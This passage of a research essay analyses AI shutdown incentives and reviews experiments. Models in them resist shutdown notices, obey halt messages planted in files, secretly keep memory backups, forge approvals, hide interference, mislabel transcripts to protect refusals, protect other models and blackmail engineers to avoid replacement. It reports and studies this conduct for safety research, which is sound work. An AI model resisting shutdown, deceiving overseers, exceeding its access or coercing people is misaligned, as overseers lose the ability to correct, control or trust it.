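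The conditions in this section have a different kind of drawback. Forbidding the system to close the desk lowers its payoff from 9 to 7, but patients gain 4.5. Patients are worse off when a safeguard blocks good work as well as bad, or takes up people's time. A low-impact term might stop the system from correcting the records, and an overseer who meets the vigilance condition by always pressing the button loses the system's entire value of 2.8.

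Under the ranked objectives, staff would have to approve every action. Suppose these approvals reduce the system's value to the hospital by c, and that without them the system would close the desk with probability r. The hospital then gets 2.8 − c with approvals and 2.8 − 4.5r without them, so approvals are worth having if c is below 4.5r. If r is 0.1, the hospital should accept a reduction of up to 0.45, about a sixth of the system's value.

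## Experiments on shutdown with language models

Whether staff should have to approve every action depends on how likely the system is to close the desk without that check. For today's AI agents, the evidence comes from experiments with language models, which developers train first to predict text and then to follow instructions. A language model can act as an agent when it has access to tools such as a file system or an email account. Most of the experiments test what an agent does after a shutdown request arrives, so they are evidence about the mechanism channel.

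### The mechanism channel: carrying on after notice of shutdown

In an experiment that Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message told each model that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut it down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

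When the user's prompt explicitly told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when also told to comply even if this interfered with its task. Its resistance fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, suspected that the models couldn't tell whether finishing the problems or shutting down mattered more. In a similar set-up, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once in 7% of runs when it had no advance instruction about shutdown and in 84% when told to allow it. When the instructions said that shutdown took precedence and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. So did o3 and o4-mini in 500 runs each, even when the instructions added that a newer model would replace them. In a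 control, the shutdown notice came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

The models' control over shutdown fits the definition of an instrumental control incentive, because staying on is a means to finishing the problems only until they are finished. The models therefore didn't need a survival instinct to resist, just as Omohundro's chess robot didn't need a fear of death. For the same reason, evidence against a survival instinct isn't evidence against the incentive. The clearer instructions gave the model a stronger reason to stop without changing its reason to stay on.

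A participant in a one-week project organised by BlueDot, an AI safety training organisation, repeated part of this work with o4-mini. In 100 runs with an instruction to allow shutdown, the model resisted about 15% of the time, compared with 23.4% in the original study. With instructions modelled on DeepMind's, it never resisted in 100 runs, though the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.

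Thorstad asks how far anyone can generalise from such results. He sets out an argument in three steps. Some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, so some future systems probably will too, so some will probably resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He thinks few people will dispute the first two steps, and gives four reasons why Schlatter and colleagues' results don't establish the third:

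- Nothing of importance was at stake in the maths problems.
- This was a single study of a single task.
- After the instructions, most of the resistance came from one model in thirteen, which already had a reputation for being unusually risky.
- Clearer instructions removed the behaviour in DeepMind's follow-up.

The point about stakes is the hardest to answer, because an agent that ignores a shutdown notice to finish a quiz might still stop if it learned it was hurting people. The last two points are weaker. Rajamanoharan and Nanda didn't test Grok 4, the model that had kept resisting. And a real overseer may not have written the right instruction in advance, without which the most capable models resisted almost every time.

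### Requests that an agent can verify

*ShutdownMod* covers many more tasks. It inserts a shutdown request into a recorded run, cuts the recording off there, and prompts a model for the next step. The request has six versions, including a plain order to stop, an emergency halt from a human overseer, and a warning that the token budget is nearly used up. The model can stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or check a signature that shows whether the request comes from the trusted operator.

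The team tested seven models on 50 tasks from each of two standard collections of computing tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and on 50 recorded sessions of real developers from SWE-chat. They tried six requests at each of ten interruption points per task or session, for 63,000 tests in total. The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

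The team had earlier run the two collections of tasks without the signature check, so that the request arrived as plain text from an unknown sender. It also hid emergency-halt messages in files and query results that the agent would read during a task. An agent should ignore such a message, because anyone might have put it there. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Ignored a request, with signature check | Ignored a request, without the check | Obeyed a planted message |
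|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 looks like one of the more resistant models without the signature check, but it complied every time when the check was included. Much of the apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. An agent that obeys any message, however, is open to misuse. If a hospital's drug-ordering system behaved as Gemini did here, someone who could add a line to a supplier's stock file could probably stop the hospital's orders.

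If the drug-ordering system ignored requests as often as Qwen did, 11.7% of the time, the expected value for patients would be 2.8 − 0.3 × 0.117 × 15 = 2.27 with the signature check and 0.66 without it, compared with −1.25 when the system disables the switch. Nobody has measured these rates in a hospital, and they varied a good deal even between the two sets of programming tasks. Qwen's rate was 0.9% on one set and 11.7% on the other.

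Doubt about whether the request was genuine doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had checked the signature and confirmed the request was genuine. In one SWE-bench test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown and then asked for a delay because it had a finished fix to submit. Some of the SWE-chat failures look milder, since in 18.5% of them the agent agreed to stop but chose the option for a delay. A separate model classified the agents' reasons from what they wrote, which may not be why they failed to comply. On SWE-bench, the agents gave no reason in about half of the non-compliant responses.

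On the two sets of programming tasks, most of the agents that failed to comply issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so an overseer who watched only for refusals would miss them. The tests measure the decision to comply, which Carey and Everitt call D₂, and not the shutdown itself, S. The researchers blocked the commands that agents proposed, and a reply of "stop" doesn't show that a running system and its helper programs would have stopped.

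Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe a simulated agent that tried to preserve itself. The agent, a Gemini model, was instructed to comply gracefully if the operator shut it down. When the operator asked it to wind up its work, it publicly backed up its memory files and asked readers to keep copies. Told to remove the backup, it did so for show and secretly kept another copy. A copy of the files isn't a second running system, but it would help someone start one. Hiding that copy from the operator also belongs to the belief channel. This is one transcript from a search for bad behaviour, so it shows that a current model can act this way but not how often it would.

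### The belief channel: false reports

The same study includes a case that resembles the drug-ordering system hiding its fault. Gemini, in charge of a simulated company's security, made unauthorised changes and forged a manager's approval. After learning that it could lose its access for such changes, it deleted files. Anyone deciding whether to remove that access would have had to rely on a record the agent had altered.

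Another scenario placed twelve models on a simulated AI project that would remove part of a model's ability to report on itself, with 20 runs per model. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs, and in 11 of those it hid what it had done, so that the team would have believed the experiment had worked. Kimi K2.6 hid an intervention once, and the other ten models never did, though many interfered openly. In one run, Gemini admitted the interference when the project leader asked specifically whether the experiment had used the approved inputs. An overseer may therefore sometimes detect a misleading summary by asking narrow, checkable questions. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, which makes it harder to know what it would do in real work.

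Lynch and colleagues' best-controlled experiment concerns models that judge other models. AI companies use such judges to label behaviour, and the labels can determine what a future model learns. The researchers took 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of Anthropic's Claude models, refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as an instruction to help with mass surveillance. They asked each judge whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. The right answer was always no. In 90 calls per condition, the judges gave the wrong answer this often:

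| Judge | Right answer would train the refusals away | No stated consequence | Wrong answer would train the refusals away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | not given here | 3.3% |

Only the stated effect of the label changes from one column to the next; the transcripts and the right answer stay the same. This is close to a direct test of an instrumental incentive, because the judge's answer depends on the answer's stated effect. When the researchers let the judges decline to give a label, Claude models usually did, but they still gave the wrong answer in 4.4% to 26.7% of calls, depending on the model. In the original test, models from other companies gave the wrong answer much less often than Claude models did (11.1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro). But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care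 about, so the comparison doesn't show that other companies' models are more reliable judges.

In a University of California study reported by Fortune (2026), models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned this behavior from human data or may have a general aversion to harming other agents. A hospital might well use a second AI system to search the drug-ordering system's logs for faults. If the second system objected to the shutdown that an honest report would cause, it could tell the overseer there were no faults, even if it had no stake in its own survival. Utility indifference compensates a system for its own shutdown, so it wouldn't remove the second system's objection to shutting down the first.

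Influence through true statements is harder to test for. In a further simulation, Claude Opus 4.5 worked as an assistant at a fictional AI company and came to believe that the company had misreported a safety result. Leadership told it to drop the matter, and the company's systems blocked its emails to outsiders. Claude then gave a frightened employee the evidence, told her that the files might soon disappear, and helped her word a question to researchers at other companies. It also warned her that she might lose her job. Lynch and colleagues have no reliable automatic way to count such cases, because each message looks reasonable by itself. Anyone testing whether an agent steers its overseer away from the shutdown button would have the same difficulty.

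### The payoff channel: blackmail

In the best-known experiment on the payoff channel, conducted in 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company and let it read emails showing that another AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair (Fortune, 2025). In most runs (84%, according to PC Gamer), the model threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

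The engineer could still switch the model off and knew everything relevant about it. The threat made doing so worse for the engineer personally, as the possible loss of a job did for the hospital's overseer. A requirement that shutdown leave people in general no worse off would give little weight to harm to one person. A count of threats doesn't show whether the model was bluffing. If it was, the threat would belong in the belief channel.

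Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) then tested 16 models. They report (as quoted by Willison) that models from every developer turned to blackmail or similar acts in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* gives a peak blackmail rate of 96% for Opus 4.

The scenario left the model two real options, accepting replacement or attempting blackmail, and the instructions told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The rates therefore measure how often a model attempts blackmail when it has no other way to avoid replacement. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally preferred ethical means of preserving itself. Thorstad's point about single studies also applies, since testing sixteen models on variations of one story gives a narrow basis for predicting their behavior elsewhere.

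The rates from 2025 no longer apply to current Claude models. Anthropic reports that no model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this evaluation. It now thinks the behaviour came mainly from the initial training on text, and that later training failed to discourage it because nearly all of that training was ordinary chat. If so, Opus 4 may have been continuing a kind of story it had learned, without necessarily working out that blackmail served a goal. The test for an instrumental control incentive may therefore predict such a model's behaviour poorly.

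Anthropic's attempts to fix the problem also show that a fix can fail to carry over to new situations. Training a model on examples of good behaviour in situations much like the test lowered its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to 3% when the examples also included reasoning about ethics. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma, worked equally well and seemed to generalise better. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Lynch and colleagues report that its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

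Outside the laboratory, a maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to coerce him into reversing his decision. Nobody was shutting the agent down, but it used the same means, pressuring the person entitled to make the decision.

Developers' reports on their 2026 models describe broader behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found attempts to bypass safety filters or network restrictions, or to gain illegitimate access to a service, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. According to Anthropic, the model made these attempts to complete the user's task and not to pursue a goal of its own, and monitoring found no evasion of oversight. By September, after incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic had raised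 its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from very low to low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) clarifies that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A monitor that looks for illegitimate acts would also have trouble with the example of the closed desk, because a system with authority over staffing can reassign two clerks without breaking any rule.

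### Dependence without a threat

None of these experiments tests whether a model avoids shutdown by making people dependent on it. *ShutdownMod* acknowledges that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would score as fully compliant. As a next step, it proposes letting agents influence whether and when the request comes. The blackmail test lets the model influence the decision, but only through a threat, which is easier to recognise in a transcript than people's dependence on the model.

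Dependence can also delay a shutdown when the system has no such aim. Suppose a company plans to retire a chat model but keeps it for another year because users who have grown attached to it protest. This would show that the exit cost influences the decision, which is the last part of the payoff channel, but not that the model had an incentive to create the attachment. It would have that incentive only if attachment raised whatever the model maximises. For example, if the company trained the model on users' ratings, and attached users gave higher ratings, the model could have an incentive to create attachment even if its training had nothing to do with retirement. Attachment could equally be a side effect of being pleasant to talk to. If the company kept the models its users would miss most, then after several generations its models would be hard to retire, whether or not any of them had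 tried to be.

Experimenters could separate the cases as in the judge experiment, by keeping the situation fixed and changing only the effect of the act. For example, a language model could run orders in a simulated hospital, with authority over the manual desk. In half of the runs, its instructions would say that the overseer will weigh the harm to patients before shutting the system down. In the other half, they would say that the overseer must shut it down at any known fault. An agent with the payoffs of the original example would close the desk only in the first half. If the staff savings alone made closing the desk worthwhile, the agent would close it in both halves.

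A higher rate of closures in the first half would be evidence that the model creates dependence in order to stay on. Equal rates would suggest that the model had another motive or hadn't connected the desk with the overseer's decision. The experiment would have to simulate weeks of work so that a fault has time to appear after the desk closes, and the instructions would have to mention the overseer's rule without revealing the purpose of the test.
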